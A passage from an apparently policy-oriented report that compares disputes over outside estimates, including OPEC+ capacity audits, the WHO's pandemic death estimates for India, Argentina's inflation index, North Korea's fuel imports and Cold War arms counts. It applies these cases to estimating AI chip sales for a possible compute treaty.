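DeGolyer and MacNaughton had much better access than any secondary source. PE Media Network reports that OPEC+ authorised the firm to review infrastructure field by field, along with reservoir management and investment programmes. The review included the age and condition of wells, the methods operators use to maintain reservoir pressure, approved projects and drilling schedules. Many of these governments treat oilfield data as a state secret, so letting a foreign consultant see it was a political concession.

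Even with full access, capacity is partly a forecast. Nobody can meter a year of production at full rate before a field has run that way. Lawler and colleagues noted that OPEC+ had not pumped without targets for more than five years. Then the war with Iran began in February 2026 and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz. Iraq's oil ministry announced only in late June that the assessment of its capacity had started, although all the work was scheduled for January to September. The assessors were estimating how much Iraq could sustainably produce while it could hardly export.

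### Separate arrangements for Russia, Venezuela and Iran

The firm was to assess 19 of the 22 countries. Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm, according to people who spoke to Lawler and colleagues. Sanctions might also have made it hard for the firm to work in those countries.

OPEC+ gave way to the objection and planned to appoint an Indian firm to assess Russia and Venezuela. This is presumably Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing, which OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, named as a second assessor in a statement of 16 November 2026. Iran chose not to have its fields assessed, so its capacity for 2027 would be the secondary sources' estimate of its average output from August to October 2026.

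Three ordinary monthly estimates would therefore also set Iran's quota. This reverses Iran's usual incentive to hide shipments, because any cargo the analysts missed in those months would lower its baseline. The war made the choice look even worse, since wartime output is a poor guide to what a country could produce in peace.

A single set of quotas for the 22 countries would therefore have been based on capacity figures from two firms and one tally of recent output. A delegate defended this to Lawler and colleagues as the flexibility needed to reach agreement. Three governments refused an American measurer outright, and the others let them have a different one. That precedent matters for an AI treaty because the obvious analysts are all American.

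### Why Iraq called 4.9 million too low

The plan was to set each country's quota at the same percentage of its capacity, according to Enterprise's *Opec+'s new capacity audit, explained*, which cites Bloomberg. Under such a rule, a larger quota for one member means smaller quotas for the rest.

Suppose the group's capacity is 40 million b/d and it wants to produce 34 million. Each member gets a quota of 85% of its capacity, so a country assessed at 4.9 million gets 4.17 million. If that country's capacity rises to 5.9 million on paper, the group's total becomes 41 million, and the percentage has to fall to 82.9% to keep output at 34 million. The country's quota rises to 4.89 million, a gain of about 730,000 b/d, and the other members' combined quotas fall by the same amount. A member with a capacity of 12 million b/d would lose about 250,000.

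Iraq's numbers are close to those. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) cites people with knowledge of the matter who said the preliminary assessment put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million b/d. Iraq said this was too low. Kazakhstan, which has produced well above its quota, also said its own result was too low.

Reports differ on what figure Iraq thought was right. IranOilGas Network's *Iraq formally asks OPEC for 6 Mln bpd quota* reports a request for a baseline of 6 million b/d. Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Mohsen al-Mandalawi, the deputy prime minister for energy, spoke of a quota of 5.9 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* relays a Bloomberg account of a much smaller dispute,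 between an assessed capacity of 5 million and an Iraqi claim of 5.2 million.

If Bloomberg is right, the two sides were about 4% apart. The secondary sources have differed by that much over OPEC's total output, so no outsider could have shown that Iraq was wrong, though outsiders could show that a claim of 6 million was. The IEA's estimate of 4.87 million b/d is within 30,000 of the consultants' reported 4.9 million. The IEA worked from outside and the consultants had permission to inspect the fields, so their agreement is fairly good evidence for a figure near 4.9 million, provided that the consultants did not use the IEA's number. The agreement is also awkward for OPEC, which had dropped the IEA as unreliable.

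The arguments in the press reports are mostly about money. A senior Iraqi energy official told Reuters that the country needed higher production to support its economy, and that Saudi Arabia and others did not face the same pressure. Analysts at the bank DNB Carnegie noted that Iraq has long argued that output limits make it harder to pay for reconstruction. These may be good reasons to give Iraq a bigger quota, but they are irrelevant to how much its fields can produce.

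Iraq objected to a capacity figure of 4.9 million b/d, well above its existing ceiling of 4.431 million. Its quota would have been a percentage of that capacity, and anything below about 90% would have lowered its ceiling. A low percentage was quite likely. Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that Rystad expected demand for crude from the 17 countries with quotas to be 28.5 million b/d in early 2027, against combined targets of 34.45 million.

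### The meeting of 29 November 2026

Two weeks before the ministers met, Al Ghais said that OPEC+ had established members' capacities for the first time "through an independent and objective process". The ministers were due to adopt the figures on 29 November and use them to set quotas for 2027, but they did neither.

Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports that their statement cited market conditions and uncertainty and postponed the decision to 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market permitted. Countries that wanted further talks with the consultants had until the end of March. But delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that Iraq had challenged the findings and held up the assessment. They also said that existing targets would continue through the first quarter of 2027. Unusually, the statement did not list those targets.

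The uncertainty was real, since wars were affecting both Gulf and Russian exports. Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad, thought that flexibility made sense, though he also called the outcome "a decision not to decide". But at their previous meeting, months into the war with Iran, the ministers had affirmed the importance of completing the assessment for use in 2027, according to the statement reproduced in Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*. By November, the members had also seen their numbers.

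Russia, like Iraq, had something to gain from delay. It produced 8.4 million b/d in October against a quota of almost 10 million, so an honest capacity figure might have reduced its quota. The reports contain no claim that Russia asked for the postponement. On 6 December Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said that the current quotas would continue into 2027 and that new ones would not be final until June, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Current OPEC+ Quotas Presently Set to Remain in Effect Next Year* (2026).

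### Threats to leave, and one departure

In June 2026, Iraqi officials raised the possibility of leaving OPEC and then retracted it, according to World Oil's *Iraq seeks higher OPEC quota amid post-war production push* (2026). On 30 November, three people told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or quitting. One of them, a senior energy official, said Baghdad leaned toward suspension. Officials had discussed that option four days earlier and then called their Saudi counterparts to press for a higher quota, which the Saudis refused.

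Iraq's oil ministry denied that the country was considering suspension or withdrawal, and said that Iraq had no dispute with Saudi Arabia and that its position on capacity was purely technical (Lee 2026, *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*). The denial of any dispute is hard to believe, because Mandalawi had publicly asked for 5.9 million b/d. Iraq was still a member in early December 2026, and the denial about membership may well be true now that the postponement has given it until March to argue with the consultants.

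The UAE was the only country to leave in 2026, on 1 May. Its exit was about quotas, but a measured capacity figure does not seem to have provoked it, since the assessments were due to run until September and the group had no result yet to adopt. Reuters links the departure to the UAE's years of seeking a higher quota, and Hürriyet Daily News links it to anger at quotas set under Saudi leadership.

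The assessment would probably have helped the UAE. Enterprise puts the UAE's capacity at 4.85 million b/d, and its December 2025 target of 3.40 million was 70% of that. Iraq's target that month was 85% of the IEA's later estimate of its capacity. Setting every member's target at the same percentage of capacity should therefore have raised the UAE's share of the total quota. The UAE left anyway, perhaps because it doubted that the other members would adopt the figures, or because it wanted no production ceiling. Angola remains the only member to have left soon after an unfavorable outside assessment.

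### Who chooses the measurers

Members sometimes dispute the monthly estimates. The IEA lost its place as a source over its estimates, or at least over the opinions that accompanied them, and Saudi Arabia asked the sources to change what they counted for June 2025. But OPEC kept publishing an average every month, and members kept accepting it. A bad monthly estimate can bring a country an awkward headline or a demand for extra cuts later, but a new estimate follows in a few weeks. A capacity assessment, by contrast, sets a country's share for a year, and every other member's share depends on it.

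In both cases, the countries being measured choose who measures them. Ministers vote on the list of secondary sources. They also approved the method for assessing capacity and would have had to approve the results, which is how Iraq could hold up the assessment.

This arrangement has some advantages. A country that overproduces would like lenient analysts, while one that keeps to its quota would like strict ones, at least for its neighbours. A list that all members accept is therefore unlikely to favour any one of them by much. Governments are also more likely to accept a figure from a body they helped to choose.

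The protection fails when the members want the same thing. Hardly any oil exporter had a reason to defend an agency that represented consumers and called for an end to new oil investment. The protection is also weak against the most powerful member. Riyadh made its request about the June data only months after the committee had replaced two of the sources. There is no evidence that any firm changed an estimate to keep its place, but the firms knew that ministers could remove them without giving a technical reason.

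DeGolyer and MacNaughton's position was open to a similar doubt because the firm had audited the reserves of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, before Aramco sold shares in 2019. PE Media Network treats that work as a reason to trust the firm, but a government in dispute with Saudi Arabia could as easily find it suspicious. The reported Iraqi complaints, however, are about the number, not about who produced it.

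A compute-weighted trigger would resemble the capacity assessment more than the monthly estimates, because it would depend on each country's share and have a lasting effect. An obvious precaution is to have the parties agree on the analysts and the method before anyone knows the results. OPEC+ members, including Iraq, did this when they approved the mechanism a year before they were due to adopt the figures, but the agreement broke down when Iraq saw its own figures.

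## Other cases where outside estimates were set against official figures

Iraq could delay OPEC's capacity figures because the other members needed its consent. Governments have also opposed outside estimates of deaths, inflation, fuel deliveries and troop numbers, but not all of them could block those estimates.

### India and the WHO's estimate of pandemic deaths

India officially counted about 481,000 Covid-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, according to Michigan Public (2022). On 5 May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated the pandemic's death toll there at 4.74 million, nearly ten times the official count.

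The two figures measure different things. The official count covers deaths that the authorities attributed to the disease. The WHO estimated excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths from all causes − deaths expected without the pandemic

This total also includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. Those deaths could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

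*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used for India. The WHO had no monthly national totals, so it used registered deaths from 17 of the country's 36 states and territories and assumed that these places accounted for the same share of national deaths as before the pandemic. For example, if they normally had 60% of the deaths and recorded 900,000 in a month, the estimated national total would be 1.5 million. The 95% interval for India's excess deaths was 3.31 to 6.45 million.

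In February 2022 India's National Statistical Office (2022) told the UN Statistical Commission that the WHO should hold back its estimates of Covid-19 deaths until it had dealt with members' concerns. The release was delayed. Some of the WHO's advisers warned that they would publish the numbers themselves if the agency did not, according to Scroll.in's *India delaying publication of WHO's estimates on global Covid-19 deaths*, which cites a New York Times report. Two days before the WHO published the estimates, the Indian government released its death registrations for 2020. India's health minister later told the WHO's assembly that the country was "dismayed and concerned", according to The Hindu's *Dismayed and concerned, Health Minister tells WHO assembly*.

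In the Press Information Bureau's *Excess Mortality Estimates by WHO* (2022), the health ministry objected, correctly, that the WHO had taken data for 17 states from websites and the press. It also argued that a "one size fits all" model could not suit a country as large and varied as India. Other objections were misplaced. For example, the ministry criticized the use of temperature and test results to predict deaths, but an official explained in IndiaSpend's *India's Objections To WHO COVID-19 Mortality Estimates Are Misleading, Experts Say* that the WHO used that model for countries without monthly death data.

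The ministry's strongest argument was that it now had an actual count for 2020, but the worst wave came in 2021. The count also looked odd, because the ministry's table shows fewer deaths in 2020 (8.12 million) than in 2019 (8.30 million), and the proportion of deaths registered rising from 92% to 99.9% during a year of lockdowns. Gupta and Banaji (2025), in *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India’s Covid-19 Tragedy?*, offer a likelier explanation. The official survey used to estimate total deaths depends on local interviews, which its staff could not carry out during the lockdown.

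The government's later data allow a better test. Office of the Registrar General, India's *Vital Statistics of India Based on the Civil Registration System 2022* gives 10.22 million registered deaths in 2021 and 8.65 million in 2022. In 2019 there were 7.64 million. If deaths had stayed at the 2019 level, 2020 and 2021 together would have had 3.06 million fewer registrations. Some deaths are never registered, so this number has to be scaled up:

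- If 92% of deaths were registered, as the official survey found for 2019, the excess was 3.3 million.
- If 71.6% were registered, as a separate government household survey found, the excess was 4.3 million.

Gupta and Banaji prefer the second figure. They were not neutral, having published a similar estimate in 2022, but anyone can repeat the calculation. Registration may have been improving anyway. But even if the whole rise between 2019 and 2022 was normal growth, spread evenly over the three years, registrations in 2020 and 2021 would still have been about 2.1 million above normal. That is more than four times the official toll, without counting unregistered deaths.

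According to Gupta and Banaji, the government had still not acknowledged a higher toll by mid-2025. The WHO published its estimates without the government's agreement. The WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths worldwide at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported Covid-19 deaths.

India was wrong about the size of its death toll, but it had reason to distrust the WHO's modelling. The WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, with a 95% interval of 161,000 to 229,000. It then found a fault in how it had adjusted the earlier data and cut the estimate to 122,000, far below that interval. An interval covers only the kinds of error the modellers allowed for, and this limit also applies to intervals on chip estimates. The WHO published all its data and code, so outsiders could look for such faults.

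### Argentina's inflation index

Economists and politicians had disputed Argentina's official inflation figures since 2007, according to MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina* (2013). For 2012, the national statistics institute, INDEC, reported inflation of just under 11%, while private consultancies put it at about 25%. The government had a financial reason to prefer the lower figure because it had issued bonds whose value rose with the official index.

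Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* reports that Argentina's government also fined statisticians whose figures contradicted INDEC's. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began to announce a monthly average of the private estimates without naming the firms behind it. OPEC's method is similar, except that OPEC names its sources. Anonymity protected the firms, but outsiders couldn't tell how far the firms had copied one another. A treaty on AI compute could face the same trade-off with analysts who work inside a country that dislikes their results.

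The International Monetary Fund (IMF) took up the dispute because its members must give it accurate data. In February 2012 its board regretted the lack of progress in bringing Argentina's price index into line with international guidelines and called for remedial measures (IMF, 2012). A year later it issued a declaration of censure and set a deadline of 29 September 2013 (IMF, 2013). The IMF had never censured a member in this way before, and Argentina could eventually have lost its voting rights (Gulf News, *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*).

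President Cristina Fernández denied wrongdoing. The Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method* reports that the economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained of a "double standard" but promised a new index by the end of the year. In December 2013 the IMF's board noted that Argentina had still not adopted the measures the board had asked for (IMF 2013). The IMF lifted the censure only in November 2016, almost a year after a new government had taken office, and praised the improvement in the consumer price index (IMF 2016).

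The IMF only had to find that INDEC's methods fell short of an international standard, not that the private estimate of 25% was right. It then pressed Argentina to produce a better official figure, with the private estimates serving as a stopgap. Argentina took four years to fix its statistics, and the change of government may have mattered more than the censure. That delay would be too long for a treaty trigger.

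### Fuel deliveries to North Korea

In December 2017 the UN Security Council limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. States must tell a sanctions committee how much they sell, and once sales reach the cap, all states must stop selling for the rest of the year. Of these cases, this is the closest to a treaty trigger, because reaching the cap changes what every state must do.

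North Korea also buys fuel that nobody reports, much of it from ships that transfer their cargo at sea. The United States estimated these deliveries from images of tankers and a simple product:

barrels delivered = number of deliveries × tanker capacity × proportion of the tank filled

Analysts could count ships and look up their capacity, but they had to assume how full each one was. For the first five months of 2018 the United States listed 89 deliveries. According to Newstalk ZB's *UN experts*, these totaled nearly 1.4 million barrels if the tankers were about 90% full, and more than 500,000 if they were one-third full. The claim that North Korea had broken the cap was therefore wrong only if the tankers sailed more than two-thirds empty on average, and smugglers have little reason to run tankers that empty.

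A later American report covered January to October 2019. Full tankers would have delivered almost eight times the annual cap, according to The Korea Times (2020), so tankers one-third full would have delivered more than two and a half times the cap. The UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions, recorded that Russia and China asked for "more conclusive evidence".

In July 2020, 43 countries complained that North Korea had passed its annual fuel limit again. NK News' *North Korea may have exceeded its yearly fuel cap* reports that the panel counted 56 shipments in five months and thought the country might have reached the cap as early as January. China and Russia dismissed the findings as "based on assumptions and estimations", according to the Taipei Times (2020). The findings did rely on assumptions and estimates, but OPEC's secondary sources also assume how full tankers are, and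 OPEC still uses their figures to judge compliance.

For 2021, states told the committee they had sold North Korea just over 38,000 barrels, while the panel's draft report put imports at 525,000 or more, according to NK News' *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*. The official number was almost certainly far too low. Whether North Korea broke the cap that year is less certain, because the lowest estimate exceeded it by only 5%, and a small reduction in the assumed cargoes would have put that estimate below the cap.

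Fifty countries endorsed the claim that North Korea breached its oil import cap in 2021. *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (NK News, 2024) reports that 55 countries endorsed the claim for 2023 and estimated imports of up to 1.5 million barrels. These endorsements had diplomatic weight, but the governments were signing a shared assessment rather than each making its own measurement.

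The sanctions committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China could block a formal finding no matter how many other countries signed. Both had a reason to block it, since a finding would have required them to stop even their declared sales. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The day after the panel closed, the White House accused Russia of shipping refined fuel to North Korea above the cap, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. White House* (2024). If the accusation was correct, Russia, one of the governments that had demanded better evidence, was itself supplying fuel in breach of the cap.

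### Troops in Vienna, submarines in Moscow

In October 1973, diplomats from twelve NATO countries and seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began meeting in Vienna to negotiate cuts to their forces in Central Europe. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes weekly meetings that had already gone on for seven years. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty, largely because the two sides never agreed on how many soldiers the East had.

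NATO wanted each side to come down to about 700,000 ground troops, so the size of each side's cut depended on its starting number. In 1976 the Eastern delegations declared about 805,000 troops, which meant a cut of 105,000, but NATO estimated that the East had roughly 960,000, which meant a cut of 260,000. NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* reported that NATO presented new statistics that December showing that the East's ground armies outnumbered its own by more than 150,000. The Eastern figures showed the two sides about level, so almost all of the lead that NATO wanted to remove was in dispute.

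NATO's estimate of Eastern troop numbers was also partly negotiated. Declassified papers, including the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, refer to a "bureaucratic mechanism" by which the allies agreed on their estimates. In instructions also released by the CIA, an American delegation was told to register a reservation if a NATO conference voted for totals well above those agreed in June. The allies could not show the East most of their evidence without revealing how they had gathered it.

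For years the United States insisted that the sides agree on Eastern numbers before signing anything. According to another CIA document, it later considered setting this demand aside if the Soviet Union accepted reductions that the West could verify. By 1986 the West was proposing inspections, which would have replaced the argument about past numbers with direct evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* welcomed the idea after "years of sterile debate", but said the West was asking for too many inspections.

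The Warsaw Pact published detailed figures for its forces for the first time on 30 January 1989. It still claimed "rough parity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, but an American official called the numbers "in the right ballpark", according to the same newspaper's *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. New talks then led to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, under which states declared their own forces and let the others inspect them to catch false reports. Bluth, who studied newly opened archives, writes that the Eastern side sought to preserve its advantages, which suggests that it knew it had some.

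In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over long-range nuclear weapons, Soviet negotiators were reluctant to give figures for their own weapons and for years worked from American ones. In 1972 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, complained about the confusion this caused. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records him telling the Soviet side that he had given its ambassador a set of figures, and that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had then handed him a paper listing 62 submarines and 950 missile launchers. Kissinger had taken these for his own numbers. The agreement both governments signed that year made 62 and 950 the Soviet limits.

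The number was easy to accept because it described what the Soviet Union might build and allowed more submarines than the Americans had. But the two sides argued about how many modern submarines the Soviet navy already had, and Kissinger did not believe the Soviet claim of 48. A higher starting number would have let the Soviet Union build more new submarines before it had to retire older missiles, so it gained from overstating its forces, as Iraq gained from a high baseline in 2016.

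By the time of the second SALT treaty in 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on a full table of their forces as of 1 November 1978. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the table.

| Weapons, 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
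| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

A plausible reason why only the weapon figures could be settled is that satellites could photograph missile silos, shipyards and bomber bases, and each government knew that the other was counting. A false figure for silos would probably have been found out. Soldiers live indoors, and the sides could also disagree about who was a soldier, for instance when a man in uniform worked on construction. Rivalry and secrecy don't explain the difference, because the estimators in both talks belonged to a rival government and kept their methods secret. AI chips resemble the soldiers in that a satellite can photograph the building but not what is inside it.

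### Ships' tonnage as a treaty threshold

Some shipping treaties already depend on commercial data, as a compute treaty might. Some conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, enter into force only after ratification by a set number of states that together hold a set share of the world's merchant tonnage. The 2004 convention on ballast water required 30 states with 35% of the tonnage. The IMO takes the fleet figures from a commercial ship register now owned by S&P Global, which also owns two of OPEC's secondary sources. In late 2015 new ratifications brought the share so close to 35% that the IMO had to recheck the figures before confirming that the threshold had not been reached. Finland's accession in September 2016 raised the share to 35.14%, and the convention entered into force a year later. A margin of 0.14 percentage points was enough because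 the register lists individual ships, each with a permanent number and normally one flag, and governments can check the entries against their own records, but there is no comparable public register of AI chips.

### What went with acceptance

| Case | What was at stake | Was the estimator a rival? | Was the method public? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's pandemic deaths | Reputation | No | Yes, with data and code | WHO uses its estimate; India rejects it |
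| Argentina's inflation | Bond payments, standing in the IMF | No | In part | Argentina improved its own index |
| North Korea's fuel | Whether all sales must stop | Yes | In part | No agreed figure |
| Troops in Central Europe | Size of the cuts | Yes | No | No agreed figure |
| Soviet submarines (SALT) | Weapons limits | Yes | No | Soviet side used American figures |
| Merchant tonnage | Entry into force | No | Ship-by-ship register | States accept the register |

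Publishing the method did not persuade the government concerned. The WHO disclosed the most, but India still rejected its estimate, while the Soviet Union accepted numbers from American intelligence. Disclosure did help third parties, who could check the estimate for India against later death registrations and see that it was about right. Such a check would be useful to members of a treaty when they have to decide whether another member's objection is serious.

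Outside estimates tended to be accepted when they covered things both sides could count one by one, such as ships and missile launchers, and when they were generous to the state they described. Whether the estimate came from a rival does not separate the cases well, since rivals' estimates met strong resistance over fuel and troops but not over submarines. High stakes do not separate them well either, since the ballast water convention imposed real costs on shipowners and a great deal depended on the SALT limits.

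The evidence is thin, with so few cases that one more could change the pattern. The four main cases were included because they were disputes, and an outside estimate that every government accepts leaves much less of a record. They therefore probably exaggerate how often states refuse to accept outside estimates. Some features also occurred together, since the estimators with secret methods were the rivals, and the things that were easiest to count also had the clearest definitions.

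The decision rules mattered more obviously, because they determined what a refusal could achieve. India could delay the WHO's estimates but not suppress them. Russia and China could stop the sanctions committee from acting, and either side in Vienna could prevent a treaty. For the ballast water convention, the IMO added up the tonnage of the ratifying states and announced the result without a vote. A compute treaty could copy this by naming the official who applies the formula and specifying the data to use. States would then have to settle their objections to the analysts before signing, when they could still refuse to join.

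## Counting AI chips from company accounts and supply-chain research

No public register lists individual AI chips, and most chip designers do not publish how many they sell. But publicly traded companies must report their revenue, and an analyst who knows roughly what a chip costs can divide revenue by price to estimate the number sold, much as an oil analyst estimates a country's production from tanker shipments. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI chip sales sets out this calculation in detail, and the group publishes its code for Nvidia, Google and AMD so that outsiders can repeat the work.

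### From revenue to a number of chips

For each model of chip in each quarter, the calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia publishes most of what analysts need for the first term. It splits its data-centre revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly chips and the servers that hold them. Compute revenue rose from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $102.3 billion in the following year. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent from this for software and cloud services.

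Nvidia does not consistently break sales down by model, so Epoch AI estimates each model's share from executives' statements to investors. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia said that Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100, made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Epoch AI takes chip prices from press reports and other analysts.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI puts the average price of the early Blackwell chips between $33,000 and $42,000, which gives:

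- $11 billion ÷ $42,000 = about 260,000 chips
- $11 billion ÷ $33,000 = about 330,000 chips

Each of these chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's sales were between 660,000 and 840,000 H100-equivalents.

The full model has a range for every price and for many of the shares, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. One draw might use a Blackwell price of $35,000 and give 314,000 chips, and the next might use $40,000 and give 275,000. The median result becomes the estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the results to the 95th.

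According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most intervals is about twice the lower end. The Nvidia intervals are narrower. In a January 2026 table, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 201,000 B200s, the first main Blackwell chip, in the last calendar quarter of 2024, with an interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

### What a chip costs

The random draws cannot correct a wrong price range, and prices are hard to estimate because large customers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside finished servers. Nvidia also books part of a server's price as networking revenue.

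Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that networking accounts for at most about 18% of the rack price, and subtracting that share from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per chip. Epoch settled on $35,000 to $40,000 and then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The 90% interval for Blackwell chips therefore depends partly on Epoch's judgement about how wide the price range should be.

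### The check against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its close relative, the H200) and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. His Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the usual count is 3 million. The table compares his figures with the model's, and the last row converts both to H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per Blackwell chip.

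| Shipped outside China through October 2025 | Nvidia | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| H100-equivalents | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The two errors almost cancel in the number of chips but cancel less in compute, because the model overcounts the weaker chips and undercounts the stronger ones.

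Nobody has been able to test the secondary sources' oil estimates even this well, but the Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the group fixed a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. The corrected estimate of Hopper chips was higher than Nvidia's disclosed figure, so the group raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost its original level. Using Nvidia's disclosure this way was reasonable, but the match doesn't confirm the model's accuracy, because the group had adjusted the model to fit that figure.

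The Blackwell comparison is more informative. If every Blackwell estimate in the January table had been at the top of its 90% interval, the total would have been 2.97 million chips, still slightly below Nvidia's 3 million. The intervals were therefore too narrow, unless Huang rounded up generously. If he rounded 5.5 million pieces of silicon up to 6 million, the true number would be 2.75 million chips, which is consistent with the intervals. Epoch AI thinks the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down. It suggests instead that it may have assumed prices that were too high, or too few sales of the cheaper Blackwell variants.

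Huang's average price is also hard to reconcile with the accounts. He said that 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper chips, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. It resolved the conflict mostly by assuming an average price closer to $30,000. Server parts and rounding may explain the rest of the gap.

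Nvidia's figures are also self-reports, though from a company rather than a government. Auditors check its revenue, and it can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so its accounts deserve more trust than an oil ministry's monthly output figure. But the details that let analysts split revenue by chip model are mostly voluntary, and Nvidia could stop disclosing them if a treaty made them sensitive.

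### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Until 2026 Google kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so it had no TPU sales to report. Epoch AI looks instead at Broadcom, the company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and sells them to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. It said custom processors made up around 65% of this revenue in one quarter of that year, which suggests $13 billion for the full year. Other evidence suggests Google paid about $12 billion of this.

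Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The group considers margins between 50% and 65% plausible. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60%, and about $2,860 at 65%. The estimated number of chips is 30% lower at the highest margin than at the lowest.

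The mix of chip models matters even more, because an analyst can count a company's chips almost correctly and still badly misjudge how much compute they provide. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly Google moved to newer TPUs. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their compute by 36%.

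The first estimate of the total number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was based on two sites built for the AI company Anthropic. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, used satellite data and Amazon's own statements to estimate that these sites held about 1.3 million of the chips. They judged that this was about half of the total, so they estimated 2.5 million overall, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

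In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million chips. Epoch AI's first estimate was about 1.8 times that number, and even the low end of its range was well above it. Epoch had noted in its January table that it was "relatively confident" of a total above 2 million. It corrected the estimate in March, which removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents.

Supply-chain research had come closer. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. It based the forecast on the packaging capacity set aside for Amazon at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. You and colleagues knew of the forecast but thought it was too low, because the two data centres seemed to hold so many chips already. The satellite evidence showed that Amazon had a very large number of chips, but not what share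 of them was at those two sites.

### Huawei in 2025

Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange and does not publish its sales of Ascend chips, so analysts can't calculate chip counts from its revenue. Epoch AI instead uses other organisations' estimates, which differ severalfold for 2025. The table also gives approximate H100-equivalents, counting each Ascend 910B as 0.34 of an H100 and each newer 910C as 0.77, the ratings implied by Epoch AI's data.

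| Estimate for 2025 | 910B chips | 910C chips | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's total is four times the Commerce Department's but differs by only 15% from that of Bernstein, an investment research firm. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's compute is still about 40% higher than Bernstein's, because SemiAnalysis thinks that Huawei had mostly switched to the stronger chip.

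Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure might cover only chips made entirely within China. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei relied on imports for two of the main parts of its Ascend chips, the processor dies (from TSMC) and the high-bandwidth memory. If the department left out Ascends with imported parts, its number could be correct but wouldn't measure China's compute. The disagreement over whether Nigeria's Agbami field produces crude or condensate is similar. The department also enforces the export controls, and a low figure makes them look effective.

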